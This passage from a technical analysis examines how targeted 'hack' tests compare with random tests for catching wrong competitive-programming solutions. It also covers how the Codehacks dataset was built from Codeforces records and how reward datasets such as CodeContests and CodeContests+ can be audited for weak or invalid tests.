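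A larger weakness of the experiment is that adding the hacking inputs made the test sets bigger as well as more varied. If the model generates three ways for a program to fail, it can add 30 tests to the existing 30. No version of the test set had extra random inputs instead, so some of the gain may come from the number of tests. When He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the tests on another set of problems, precision fell by 5.9 points, which suggests that the number does matter. (Removing 60% of AtCoder's official tests lowered precision by only 0.6 points.) But the number of tests can't explain cases like the falling heights, where another 30 random lists would almost certainly have missed the error.

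The three models that wrote the programs all date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The hacking inputs' near-total success against the 7B model's programs at level 2 is therefore probably a poor guide to what such inputs would catch today.

### Errors that random tests find

Random tests can also find errors that official tests have missed. *Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) examined 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems and found 3,440 wrong programs, with at least one for 43.4% of the problems. Hort and Moonen say the programs came from AtCoder. They describe the extra tests as randomly generated and contrast them with hacks written by people.

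If a program fails on 1% of random inputs, 30 official tests that are no better than random will miss the error 74% of the time, while 1,000 random tests will miss it about once in 23,000 times. A researcher with plenty of computing time can therefore find many errors without understanding any of the programs.

The 3,440 wrong programs are about 0.6% of those examined. The true share of wrong programs may be higher, because random testing finds the errors with a fairly large q but doesn't show how many others remain.

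The same limitation affects the dataset from this work. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) searched about 400,000 submissions and published 3,043 accepted but wrong programs for 324 problems as *TrickyBugs*. They describe the errors as corner cases. If random tests found these errors, as Hort and Moonen's account implies, a comparison that uses only these programs would favour random tests. It would almost inevitably leave out programs that fail only on inputs such as deep trees or Thue–Morse strings. The dataset is still useful for checking whether a new test set catches the errors that are easier to find, especially as the first release, *TrickyBugs* (2023), includes inputs that break the programs.

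*Who Judges the Judge* also shows why common measures of test quality can't replace this kind of experiment. The official tests had run every line of code in 88.2% of the wrong programs, and had taken every branch, meaning each decision went both ways, in 78.9%. Tests can run a faulty line without exposing the bug. For example, a line that overflows a 32-bit total on large inputs still gives the right result on small ones.

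These measures also overlook speed. The HARDTESTS paper compared its tests with those from SymPrompt, a method that asks a language model for inputs that will run as much of a program's code as possible. Of 163 programs written by GPT-4o, 36 were too slow. SymPrompt's inputs were small and made none of them time out, whereas the HARDTESTS inputs caught all 36. For one problem, however, the HARDTESTS inputs also rejected the only correct program, because the time limit was too tight for the machine running it.

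### Fifty inputs of each kind

A fair comparison uses equal numbers of targeted and random tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, made this comparison with coding agents, language models that can write and run programs. Each agent received a problem statement and one correct program, and produced up to 50 inputs intended to make incorrect programs fail. It had no access to the programs that would later run on those inputs, so it had to predict what mistakes people might make.

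The first comparison used 26,682 wrong programs that AtCoder had rejected across 106 problems. Fifty random inputs caught 82.7% of them. The five agents' inputs caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, so each agent missed fewer than half as many programs as the random inputs did. AtCoder's official tests, which were not limited to 50 inputs, caught 93.6%.

Xie and colleagues didn't count timeouts, because these depend partly on the speed of the machine. This makes the results more reliable but leaves out slow programs like the one that walks up the tree, where targeted tests can have the greatest advantage. The comparison also doesn't fully separate random from targeted inputs. One agent's records show that it used a random or seeded generator for about half of the problems, alongside inputs designed around particular mistakes.

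The second comparison used 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026 and 63 wrong programs written by language models. All 63 had passed the examples in the problem statement. The table shows the share of the programs that each kind of input caught, averaged over random selections from each test set.

| Inputs per problem | Random | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 57.0% |
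| 10 | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 45.3% | 95.2% |

Fifty random inputs caught fewer than half of the 63 programs. They would have caught practically all of them if each program failed on 17.5% of random inputs, so the pool must be a mixture like the one in the first table, with some programs that fail often and many that almost never do.

Random inputs did much worse here than on the AtCoder programs, probably because the examples had already removed the most obviously wrong programs. For some problems, the generators also produced no valid input, which Xie and colleagues counted as catching nothing, so the 45.3% reflects some faulty generators as well as the limits of random testing.

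The pool contains only programs that at least one of the competing methods had caught, so the 95.2% isn't a share of all wrong programs. This doesn't seem to have favoured the agent, since at least one other method had also caught each program.

In a third comparison, on wrong human submissions for 24 other Codeforces problems, random inputs did better at the start. On average, the first random input caught 65% of the wrong programs that all 20 random inputs caught together. The corresponding figure for the agent's first input was 32%. From the sixth input on, each extra random input caught another 0.4% of the wrong programs, while each extra agent input caught another 2.6%. A test set with room for only a few inputs could reasonably begin with random ones.

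The agents' inputs also exposed errors in 906 (4.4%) of 20,375 programs that had passed AtCoder's official tests. This rate isn't comparable with the 0.6% from *Who Judges the Judge* because the problems and programs were different.

Some of the inputs that exposed these programs were tiny. One problem is to find the longest substring that occurs twice in a string without overlapping. An accepted program printed 0 instead of 1 for the string "aa", because it ignored a repeated single letter if the first copy was at the start of the string. The letters in a random two-letter string match one time in 26, so about 80 such strings would probably have caught the error. Long random strings would almost never catch it, because they contain longer repeats that the program handles correctly.

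### How to run a comparison

Anyone with a collection of wrong programs can run the same kind of experiment. The details matter because a poor random generator or a few invalid inputs can easily produce a large difference between how many wrong programs the targeted and random tests catch.

1. **Choose the programs first.** Take wrong programs that pass the existing tests, and don't use either kind of new test to select them. Include some correct programs too, to see how many each kind wrongly rejects.
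2. **Write a reasonable random generator.** It should produce valid inputs in both small and large sizes, and its author shouldn't look at the wrong programs. A general-purpose fuzzer, which makes arbitrary changes to existing inputs, is too weak a rival. He and colleagues tried one called AFL++ and found that many of its inputs were invalid.
3. **Decide who can see what.** If the author of the targeted tests reads the wrong programs, as a hacker does, run the final comparison on other programs for the same problems. Otherwise the result only shows that people can break programs they have studied.
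4. **Check every input.** Apply the same validator to both kinds and replace rejected inputs until each set has N valid ones.
5. **Check the expected outputs.** Run at least three independent reference solutions and discard any input on which they disagree.
6. **Run every program on every input.** Record wrong answers, crashes and timeouts separately, and repeat the timeouts.

The validator is especially important. Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 apparent discoveries, more than the 906 they kept, because only invalid inputs broke the program. People also submit invalid inputs. Hort and Moonen report that 15.4% of about a million hacking attempts on Codeforces used them.

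Agreement between reference solutions doesn't rule out mistakes either. On one AtCoder problem, Xie and colleagues used eight reference solutions to flag 123 accepted programs, but withdrew all 123 after checking 200 accepted programs and finding that most agreed with the flagged ones. Using only one reference solution would have recovered 92.5% of one agent's 589 confirmed discoveries, whereas using three recovered them all.

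The results of step 6 also show how each kind would have performed with fewer tests. If m of the N inputs break a program, the chance that a random selection of k inputs includes at least one of them is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 50 inputs, a selection of ten has a 20% chance of catching a program that only one input breaks, and a 69% chance if five inputs break it. Averaging this over all the programs gives a curve like the columns in the last table.

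Comparing a set of N random and N targeted tests with a set of 2N random tests shows how much targeting adds. Suppose 50 random tests catch 90 of 200 wrong programs, and adding 50 targeted tests raises this to 160. If adding 50 more random tests instead would have raised it only to 98, then eight of the 70 extra programs are caught because there are more tests, and the other 62 because the added tests are targeted. The experiment by He and colleagues lacks this control.

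Programs for the same problem often share a bug, so 200 programs may contain far fewer than 200 independent errors. The uncertainty can be estimated by drawing whole problems at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference thousands of times. Xie and colleagues found that the agent had a clear lead over random inputs at both 20 and 50 inputs. Its lead over the strongest other method was 14.3 points at 50 inputs (95% interval 2.8 to 33.1), and at 20 inputs the interval for this lead included zero. Even 41 problems are therefore too few to measure a moderate difference precisely.

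Comparing equal numbers of targeted and random tests doesn't account for the computation each kind takes. The agent spent 7.7 minutes and about 27,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) on each Codeforces problem, while a random generator can produce thousands more inputs with almost no computation. A second comparison should therefore give both kinds the same computing time. It should also count cases instead of files, because a single random file may contain thousands of small cases.

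## Collecting hacks from Codeforces into a dataset

Codeforces keeps records of hacking attempts, which researchers can download to get targeted tests written by people. Hort and Moonen downloaded these records in November 2024 to build the Codehacks dataset. They put the data and their scripts online as *Replication Package for "Codehacks"* (2025).

### From a million attempts to 288,617 hacks

Codeforces has a public interface, or API, through which a program can request data without reading web pages. Hort and Moonen combined it with other sources in five steps:

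1. List every contest. There were 1,928.
2. Fetch the hacking attempts for each one. They found 1,002,339 attempts in 1,647 contests.
3. Keep the successful attempts, of which there were 393,382.
4. Attach the problem statements. The API doesn't supply these, so they used a crawler, a program that reads web pages automatically, to collect statements for 5,578 problems.
5. Find the programs that the hacks broke. They found source code for only 2,196.

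They then removed 104,765 hacks whose inputs were incomplete. This left 288,617, or about 52 per problem.

The first three steps are quick. Codeforces allows one API request every two seconds, so fetching the hacks for all 1,928 contests takes little more than an hour.

The paper gives the success rate as 42.1%, but 393,382 successes in 1,002,339 attempts is 39.2%, which the paper gives as the share of unsuccessful attempts. An accidental swap of the two percentages can't fully explain this, because the paper also divides the successes into wrong answers (31.4% of all attempts), exceeded time limits (9.1%) and other failures (1.6%), which add up to 42.1%. The percentages may come from an earlier download. Hort and Moonen left the mismatch in the published conference version. The counts are probably more reliable, since they agree with one another.

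Step 5 found one program for every 131 hacks. According to the Codeforces API documentation, a hack record lists the hacker, the person hacked and the problem, but no submission number. Hort and Moonen also couldn't crawl the source code, because the site's robots.txt file disallows crawling those pages. They instead searched Code4Bench, a collection of 3.4 million Codeforces submissions from 2018, which has no programs written later. Without the program, nobody can rerun the hack or see which mistake it exploited.

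The number of hacks for a problem also depends on its pretests. A problem may have hundreds of easy hacks if it had few pretests, or none if they were thorough. Codehacks contains more hacks for easy problems than for hard ones. Hort and Moonen suggest this may be because Codeforces has more easy problems, or because the less experienced contestants who solve them write programs that are easier to break.

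### Long inputs

The Codeforces API replaces parts of long inputs with "...", which makes those hacks impossible to reproduce. Hort and Moonen therefore dropped 104,765 successful hacks, 27% of the total.

They don't say what kinds of hack these were, but the kinds described in earlier sections need inputs of very different lengths. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from those lengths.

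| Hack | Typical input | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that defeat a greedy rule | A few numbers | Yes |
| Large circles that overflow a 32-bit total | A few numbers | Yes |
| Composite number that passes as prime | One number | Yes |
| Hash collision calculated from the code | Two strings of 15 to 90 letters | Probably |
| Thue–Morse strings | Two strings of 1,024 letters | Uncertain |
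| Birthday attack on a small modulus | Tens of thousands of strings or more | No |
| Keys that share a hash-table bucket | Tens of thousands of numbers | No |
| Array that slows down quicksort | About 100,000 numbers | No |

Most of the inputs that are too long are meant to make a program exceed its time limit. Hort and Moonen note that such a hack often needs as many lines as the problem allows. But time-limit hacks can't account for the whole loss. They made up 9.1% of all attempts, or about 91,000, so at least 13,000 of the dropped hacks must have made programs fail in some other way. Some time-limit hacks probably survived too, since a program that counts up to its input can exceed the limit on the single number 1,000,000,000.

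Someone could check this inference by counting the shortened inputs for each type of failure, since each hack record includes a verdict.

Recovering the missing inputs is harder, because a hack record shows whether the hacker used a generator but has no field for the generator's code. A collector who needs long tests will usually have to build new ones with the methods from earlier sections. Codehacks is probably a good source of short inputs that cause wrong answers, but a poor source of inputs that expose slow programs.

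### Computing the expected outputs

A hack record also lacks the correct output, so a collector has to compute it. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, used the solutions that problem setters publish after a contest. They were collecting 324 wrong programs, each for a different Codeforces problem, and wanted to test proposed inputs by comparing two outputs directly. They therefore excluded 152 of 647 problems (23%) because they have several correct outputs or require the program to interact with the judge. Each problem with several correct outputs would have needed its own checker.

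Another option is to use several accepted programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a set of 500 problems for which ten correct human solutions had to print identical outputs.

Accepted programs are a risky source of expected outputs for hacks, because every hack broke a program that had been accepted until then. Suppose that 30% of the accepted programs for a problem share the mistake that a hack exposes, and that they all print the same wrong answer. If a collector runs five accepted programs and takes the majority output, that output will be wrong about 16% of the time. If the collector requires ten programs to agree, the hack will be discarded about 97% of the time.

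Programs that Codeforces accepted after the hack was added to the problem's tests are safer to use, since they have passed it. They can still fail on other inputs. He and colleagues generated tests for 32,500 problems from several sites and found that for 6.62% of the problems, every program they had trusted as a reference was wrong.

### Repeated hacks and planted errors

Subtracting the 104,765 incomplete hacks from the 393,382 successful ones leaves exactly 288,617, so Hort and Moonen removed nothing else. That total still includes repeated inputs and attacks on deliberately wrong programs.

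Repeated hacks are probably common. The user thespace broke 36 programs for the problem about circles but published only three input files. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) found in *Verus-SpecGym* that different attackers often submit the same hack against different programs, and they kept one copy of each. Before deleting the copies, a collector should record how many programs each input broke, because that indicates how common the mistake is.

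Sinha and colleagues found planted errors in 21 programs, about 6% of those they checked. An expert removed these programs by hand, which was feasible because the planted code was easy to spot. The 6% may not hold for hacked programs in general, because the sample had only one program per problem and strictly favored programs hacked after the contest.

Codehacks includes source code for only 2,196 programs, so a reader can look for planted errors only in those. For the rest, a collector could search for pairs of accounts in which one repeatedly hacks the other, since each record lists both. Running each input on other wrong programs for the same problem would also help, because an input that breaks none of them adds little to a test set, whether or not someone planted the error it first exposed.

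Sinha and colleagues also discarded 58 of 403 programs because a random generator found a failing input within a minute. That made sense for testing whether language models can reason about errors, but someone building tests for a reward dataset has no reason to discard an input just because a random generator could have found it.

### Wrong programs that stay "Accepted"

A collector also needs correct programs, to check that new tests don't reject them. The "Accepted" label isn't enough to identify these, because an uphack leaves the verdict of a contest submission unchanged. Under the Codeforces announcement of uphacks, one user complained that he had broken many solutions to a problem and had to open each submission to see which ones were still unbroken. Visitors who weren't logged in couldn't tell even after opening a submission, so a crawler without an account would have taken the broken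 solutions for correct programs.

These outdated labels can make a good test set look worse than a bad one. Suppose 12 of 400 accepted programs are wrong and an uphack has exposed them. A test set that includes the uphack rejects those 12 and no correct ones, yet its measured recall is 97%, while a test set without the uphack scores 100%.

ecnerwala (2021), in *Deltix Round Spring 2021 bug*, reported that he dropped from fifth place to tenth two days after a contest, when the judge apparently reran his program with uphacks included. The judge had run 137 tests on his program and 127 on others, so verdicts from the same contest can be based on different sets of tests.

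Submission records include the number of tests passed, so a collector can at least find programs that Codeforces accepted on fewer tests than it used for recent submissions. Rerunning every program on the current tests would be more reliable, but it requires the source code and the complete inputs.

### Limits on automated collection

In 2025 MikeMirzayanov wrote that he does not allow bots to scrape Codeforces to train models on its users' programs. He said that bots ignore robots.txt and seem to cause more than half of the site's downtime. The site's API provides source code only to a contest's managers, or to users for their own submissions.

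Access can also change without warning. In April 2026, Se7enn reported in *contest.standings API now restricted to gym/mashup only* (2026) that the API no longer returned standings for ordinary contests, which broke several popular tools. A commenter under a post by oversolver later found that Codeforces had restored part of this function, but only for anonymous requests that specify only a contest. In May 2026, the documentation still listed the function for fetching hacks, so the first three steps of Codehacks were probably still possible.

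WuHongxun suggested that Codeforces publish an official dataset of statements, tests and checkers. Companies would pay market rates for a licence, and academics would pay little or nothing. One unsympathetic commenter quoted the site's terms, which forbid any use that damages the site or affects other people's access to it. Another doubted that a licence would help, saying that the real problem was server load during contests and that crawlers might ignore the licence. Still, an official release could include the complete inputs and the hacked programs, the two things Codehacks lacks most.

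### Failed hacks as tests of formal specifications

Hort and Moonen discarded more than 600,000 unsuccessful hack attempts. Agarwal and colleagues used such attempts in Verus-SpecBench, a set of 581 Codeforces problems for which a language model has to write a formal specification.

A formal specification defines in logic what a program must do. Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, can check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. In Verus-SpecGym, the environment that goes with the problems, a model reads the ordinary problem statement, writes a specification, and can try it on three sample tests before submitting it.

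Each specification has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs are valid, and the postcondition defines which outputs are correct for a valid input. Either part can be too strict or too loose, so Agarwal and colleagues needed four groups of tests: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs. They sorted each hacking attempt by what happened to it on Codeforces:

| Result of the hacking attempt | The precondition must | The postcondition must |
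|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rejected the input as invalid | Reject the input | (not tested) |
| The input was valid and the attacked program's output was correct | Accept the input | Accept the output |
| The input was valid and the attacked program's output was wrong | Accept the input | Reject the output |

The official tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so they can show that a specification is too strict but not that it is too loose. The tests that a specification must reject come mainly from hacks.

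Agarwal and colleagues kept invalid inputs that are well formed but break a rule in the problem statement, such as a stick with a length of −1. They removed malformed inputs, such as one with the word "hello" where a number should be, because the program that reads the file rejects them before the specification matters. They also removed incomplete inputs and required at least five tests in every group. On average, a problem has 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs.

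A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every test. The table shows the share of specifications that passed when the only tests used were those they had to accept, and the share that passed when all four groups of tests were used.

| Model | Tests to accept | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 82% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 59% | 51% |

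About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that had passed the first set of tests were therefore too loose. One was for a problem in which a program must split the whole numbers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1. The specification only checked that the two numbers in a pair weren't both even. For the range from 3 to 6, two hacked programs paired 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. The specification accepted this, although 3 and 6 are both multiples of 3.

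The lower scores show that hacks supply examples that a specification has to reject, which official tests lack. Hacks may not be the only good source of such examples. A correct answer for the range from 3 to 6 pairs 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, and swapping the 4 and the 6 gives the same wrong output without a hack.

The scores also don't measure how many wrong programs hacks would catch that official tests miss. A judge runs a program only on valid inputs and checks only that program's own output, so an invalid input or another program's wrong output can't make it fail. Valid inputs from hacks could make it fail, but the tests behind the higher scores already included them.

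Someone building tests for programs can also use the rejected examples to test their validator and checker. A validator should reject every invalid input in the collection, and a checker should reject every wrong output. Running them on these examples first could catch a mistake like the one in the Round 891 validator.

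## Checking whether a reward dataset contains such tests

Hacks get into a reward dataset only if its makers copy them from somewhere. Codeforces adds some hacks to a problem's official tests, so a dataset with copied official tests can contain them. If the makers generate all the tests themselves, the dataset may still contain other targeted tests, but not hacks.

### Where each dataset gets its tests

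DeepMind built CodeContests to train AlphaCode, an early system for writing contest programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that a training problem has on average 2 example tests from the statement, 14.8 hidden tests and 79.1 generated ones. The hidden tests come from the pages where Codeforces shows how a program did on each test, so they can include any hack that the organizers added. The three categories don't separate hacks from the organizers' own tests.

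Those pages cut off tests longer than about 400 characters. That is enough room for two colliding strings of 90 letters, but not for two Thue–Morse strings of 1,024 letters or a file of 1,000 small cases like the ones djm03178 used as hacks. CodeContests therefore probably contains some hacks with short inputs, but very few that make a program too slow.

DeepMind's researchers made the generated tests by mutating the copied ones: flipping bits, adding to or subtracting from numbers, and swapping or changing letters. This seldom produces a new targeted test and often ruins an existing one. Changing a letter in one of two colliding strings ends the collision, and adding 1 to 3,215,031,751, the composite number that passes as prime for four bases, gives an even number. The mutated inputs are also about as short as the originals.

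The researchers kept a mutated input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. This removes many bad tests, but if 10% of all supposedly correct solutions share a mistake, it also has about a 96% chance of throwing out an input that exposes the mistake.

To check the tests, the researchers took 50 problems that a small model had solved and read one passing program for each. With only the copied tests, 62% of these programs were wrong and another 26% were too slow. After they added the generated tests and dropped problems with few tests, 4% were wrong but 42% were too slow, as one would expect when nearly all the tests are short.

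*TACO* (2023) has 26,443 problems from public datasets and other open sources. A language model produced its test inputs, according to He and colleagues and to *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). But problems taken from public datasets may have kept their old tests, so if some came from CodeContests, TACO could have inherited a few short hacks. Comparing the inputs in the two datasets would show whether it did.

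For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues replaced every test in CodeContests, so any hacks in the original are gone. For each problem, a language model predicts mistakes contestants might make, then writes a generator and about 20 commands for running it. In one published example, the generator fills a grid with the smallest value, the largest value or random values, and places buildings in the corners, in a line or in a block. None of these inputs is aimed at a particular wrong program. The dataset comes in five sizes, from 25 to 98 tests per problem, but the larger ones rerun the same commands with new random seeds, so all five miss any error that appears only on inputs the commands can't produce.

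HARDTESTS also contains only generated tests, and its "hacking inputs" target programs that a model imagined.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released about 10,000 Codeforces problems through its open-r1 project. A paper by He and colleagues describes this work as another attempt to generate more reliable tests, which suggests that at least some of the tests are synthetic. Any official tests copied from Codeforces pages would have the same length limit. A user can check for them by plotting test lengths, because the lengths of copied tests should stop abruptly at around 400 characters.

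Two datasets from 2026 build on CodeContests and CodeContests+. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran generated tests on hundreds of human submissions per problem. It then showed a language model which wrong programs had passed and which correct ones had failed, and had the model revise the generator. The resulting tests target mistakes that people made, though no contestant wrote the tests.

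*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built RobustTests by having a model write faulty programs and then tests that break them. The paper kept only faulty programs that passed some of the original tests and failed others. This leaves out the wrong programs that pass every original test, which matter most, although the new tests may still catch some of them. The dataset card lists a platform, a problem number, inputs and outputs for each problem. It has no field for where a test came from, so a user can't separate the new tests from any kept from CodeContests+.

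| Dataset | Documented source of the tests | Can hacks be among them? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Official tests shown in full, plus mutations | Yes, if short |
| TACO | Language model | Possibly, if it inherited older tests |
| HARDTESTS | Language model and its generators | No |
| CodeContests+ | Generators written by a language model | No |
| open-r1 Codeforces | At least partly generated | Yes, if it copies official tests |
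| CodeContests-O | Generators revised against human programs | No |
| RobustTests | CodeContests+ tests and a language model | No |

A "no" here means the makers didn't copy any hacks. A generator can still produce the same input as a hack by chance, especially if the input is short.

### A comparison on 2,000 problems

Shi and colleagues compared four of these datasets in their paper on CodeHacker, the automated hacking system. They drew 2,000 problems at random from CodeContests+, half of them ordinary and half needing a special checker, usually because they have several right answers. They removed invalid inputs from every dataset, then ran C++ submissions on the remaining tests. The last row shows CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's inputs added.

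| Dataset | Valid inputs | True negative rate, ordinary | True positive rate, ordinary | True negative rate, special checker | True positive rate, special checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 76.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 84.7% |
| HARDTESTS | 97.3% | 79.3% | 98.3% | 75.4% | 86.6% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 83.7% | 96.5% | 85.5% | 82.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 84.0% | 96.6% |
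| CodeContests+ with generated hacks | 100% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 96.4% |

On ordinary problems, the generated hacks reduced the share of wrong programs that pass from 14.3% to 3.7%.

HARDTESTS rejects fewer wrong programs than TACO here, even though He and colleagues built it to improve on TACO. Their own results were similar for programs written by people, with a precision of 81.5% for TACO and 79.1% for HARDTESTS, although TACO also rejected many more correct programs. HARDTESTS had its large lead on programs written by language models. A comparison based on human submissions may therefore rank datasets differently from one based on the programs that a model writes during training.

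### Hacks tested on their own targets

The hacks seem to have been tested on the same programs that CodeHacker generated them to break, which would make the 96.3% in the last row much less meaningful. CodeHacker targeted submissions that passed a dataset's tests but that the official judge had rejected. Shi and colleagues found about 6,000 of these in CodeContests+. Their paper's appendix defines the true negative rate over all submissions labelled wrong, and it doesn't describe any group of submissions that CodeHacker had not seen.

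The size of the gain also fits this explanation. The best model they tried broke 64.8% of its targets. If CodeHacker attacked every wrong program that CodeContests+ accepts and succeeded that often, direct hits alone would raise the true negative rate from 85.7% to

85.7% + 0.648 × 14.3% ≈ 95.0%

This accounts for most of the rise to 96.3%. The rest could come from hacks that broke more than one program or from using several models.

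The figure therefore mainly shows how many known wrong programs CodeHacker broke. In an extreme case, a test set could reach 100% with one input for each wrong program, even if each input broke only one program. A reward dataset is used to judge programs that haven't been written yet. On new programs from the same population, the strengthened tests should reject at least as many wrong ones as CodeContests+ does, but probably fewer than 96.3% of them. They may still do much better than CodeContests+, since contestants often make the same mistakes.

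Shi and colleagues also ran the strengthened tests on language models' solutions that CodeHacker hadn't attacked, and pass rates fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest drop was for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, from 51.0% to 47.5%, so the new tests rejected about 7% of its programs that had passed before. This suggests that the hacks catch new errors, but the true negative rate can't be calculated without knowing how many of the solutions were wrong.

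CodeContests-O has the same problem. Cai and colleagues report a true negative rate of 90.9% on about 11 million submissions, but they describe using the results of all those same submissions in each round of revision and stopping once the rates on them are high enough.

A better experiment would split each problem's wrong programs in half, write hacks against one half and measure the true negative rate on the other. Suppose 100 wrong programs pass the old tests, and hacks written against 50 of them catch 37 of those 50 but only 20 of the other 50. The hacks then catch 40% of the wrong programs they were not written against, compared with 74% of those they were.

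### Invalid inputs that hide weak tests

Invalid inputs can also make a test set look stronger than it is. Suppose a problem requires a positive number, but a mutated test contains 0. Many programs, correct or not, will divide by it and crash. The judge counts each wrong program that crashes as caught, even though the test didn't expose its mistake.

For example, suppose the valid tests for a problem reject 76 of 100 wrong programs and accept all the correct ones. Adding an invalid input that crashes half of all programs, correct or wrong, rejects 12 of the remaining 24 wrong programs. The true negative rate rises to 88%, but the true positive rate falls to 50%. Removing the invalid input lowers the true negative rate again, but it improves the tests because they no longer reject correct programs.

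Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. They noticed it on the problems with special checkers, where correcting the validators for CodeContests+ lowered the true negative rate from 82.18% to 82.08%, so the tests rejected about one fewer wrong program in every thousand. The effect is real, but it could hardly have been large, because nearly every input in the dataset was already valid.

It was probably much larger in CodeContests. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on its 1.18 million generated tests, and only 67.1% passed. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. These tests would have looked excellent if judged only by their true negative rates. Correct programs were rejected partly because CodeContests lacks checkers and compares outputs with one stored answer, even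 when a problem has many correct answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a milder form of this in the CodeContests test split, where the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution labelled correct.

Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs from CodeContests before calculating the 76.3% in the comparison, so that figure is fairer than a raw one would be. However, it describes a cleaned version of the dataset, and someone who trains on the original download gets the invalid inputs too.

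Cleaning depends on the validators, which can also be wrong. For a Codeforces problem about memory blocks of size 2^b, the statement allows b to be 0, but the CodeContests+ validator required at least 1. It would have rejected every test with a block of size 1, a corner case that a hacker might well try. For another problem, the validator accepted nearly 2 million pairs of friends when the limit was 100,000, so a correct program could run out of time. Wang and colleagues report that all their released tests passed their own validators, but they acknowledge that a validator can omit a constraint and let a few invalid inputs through. Under the validators that Shi and colleagues corrected, 99.66% of the inputs pass. The 100% in the last row of the comparison also comes from validators that had already filtered the inputs, so it has the same weakness.

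### Is a lower true positive rate a correction?

The CodeHacker paper marks a lower true positive rate as better. Shi and colleagues argue that the "correct" labels come from old verdicts, so new tests that reject a program with that label may have found an error the old tests missed. Uphacks show that this happens. But Wang and colleagues take a low rate as a sign of flawed tests, because a correct program should pass every valid test.

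Shi and colleagues aren't consistent about it either. Their introduction lists a higher true positive rate among their improvements. Correcting the checkers also raised the rate on special-checker problems from 95.5% to 96.6%, so about 1% of the accepted programs had failed because of bad checkers, not their own bugs. If a lower rate were always better, TACO would be the best dataset on those problems, since it rejects 17% of the accepted programs.

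On ordinary problems, the share of accepted programs that pass the tests is 99.0% for CodeContests, 96.0% for CodeContests+ without the hacks, and 95.9% with them. The hacks therefore lowered it by only 0.16 points, or about 16 accepted programs in 10,000. Most of those 16 are quite plausibly wrong, since *Who Judges the Judge* used extra tests and found errors in about 0.6% of accepted programs. Experts also checked 600 of the generated hacks and found them all valid, so with 95% confidence, no more than about 0.5% of the hacks are invalid.

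The same argument doesn't cover the other 4% of accepted programs, which fail the CodeContests+ tests without any hacks. Some may contain real errors. Others may have timed out on a different machine or failed because an expected output was wrong. To find out, someone could take 50 of them at random, check the inputs on which they fail, run several independent reference solutions on those inputs, and rerun any programs that timed out.

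### How to audit a dataset

An audit can show whether a dataset contains hacks and whether its tests catch the errors that hacks usually catch. A dataset can do one without the other. CodeContests probably contains hacks, but its tests let many slow programs pass, while a dataset without hacks could still catch some of these errors if its generator makes deep trees.

1. **Trace where the tests came from.** Read the paper and the dataset card, and look for a field that records each test's source. Then compare the inputs with those in Codehacks, ignoring differences in spacing. A match on a long or unusual input is good evidence that the dataset contains a hack. A match on an input such as "1 1" means nothing, and the absence of matches means little for long inputs, since Codehacks lacks most of them.
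2. **Check the inputs and outputs.** Run a validator on every input and several reference solutions on the valid ones. If this comes after the wrong programs have run, invalid inputs may already have hidden weak tests.
3. **Compare the largest test with the largest the statement allows.** Do this separately for the length of the input and the size of the numbers. A test of 400 characters holds at most about 200 one-digit numbers. A program that compares every pair makes 19,900 comparisons on those, but 20 billion on a list of 200,000. If no test comes near the limit, the dataset can't catch such a program.
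4. **Run programs that are known to be wrong.** Use several from each family in the table below, on problems that allow the input needed to break them. First build such an input and confirm that the program fails on it.
5. **Run a corrected version of each program too.** It should differ only in the mistake. If both versions fail, the test may be invalid or the time limit too tight.

| Family | Wrong program | Needed to break it | Corrected version |
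|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing modulo 2^64 | Treats substrings with equal hashes as equal, using an odd base | Two strings of 1,024 letters | Modulus 2^61 − 1 and a random base |
| Fixed seed | Quicksort that picks pivots with an unseeded generator | An array built for those pivots | Seed from a precise clock |
| Colliding keys | Stores numbers in C++'s unordered_map | Many multiples of the right prime | C++'s map |
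| Deep chain | Walks from every vertex of a tree to the root | A chain of 100,000 vertices | Adds one edge to the parent's distance |
| Wrong greedy rule | Always takes the largest coin that fits | Coins such as 1, 3 and 4 | Computes the best payment for every smaller amount first |

A program with a fixed seed will usually pass unless someone wrote a test for that exact program, so its passing is only weak evidence against the dataset. The program with colliding keys may pass because the dataset's test was built for another version of the compiler. But if the program that walks up the tree passes, the tests lack a deep tree, and other programs that are slow on deep trees will pass too.

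Step 3 can't replace step 4. A random tree can reach the size limit and still be too shallow to slow the program down.

### How many wrong programs to run

Suppose an auditor runs 30 independent wrong programs and the tests reject all of them. It would be tempting to conclude that almost no wrong program survives. But if the true survival rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no survivors among 30 would be

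0.9^30 ≈ 4.2%

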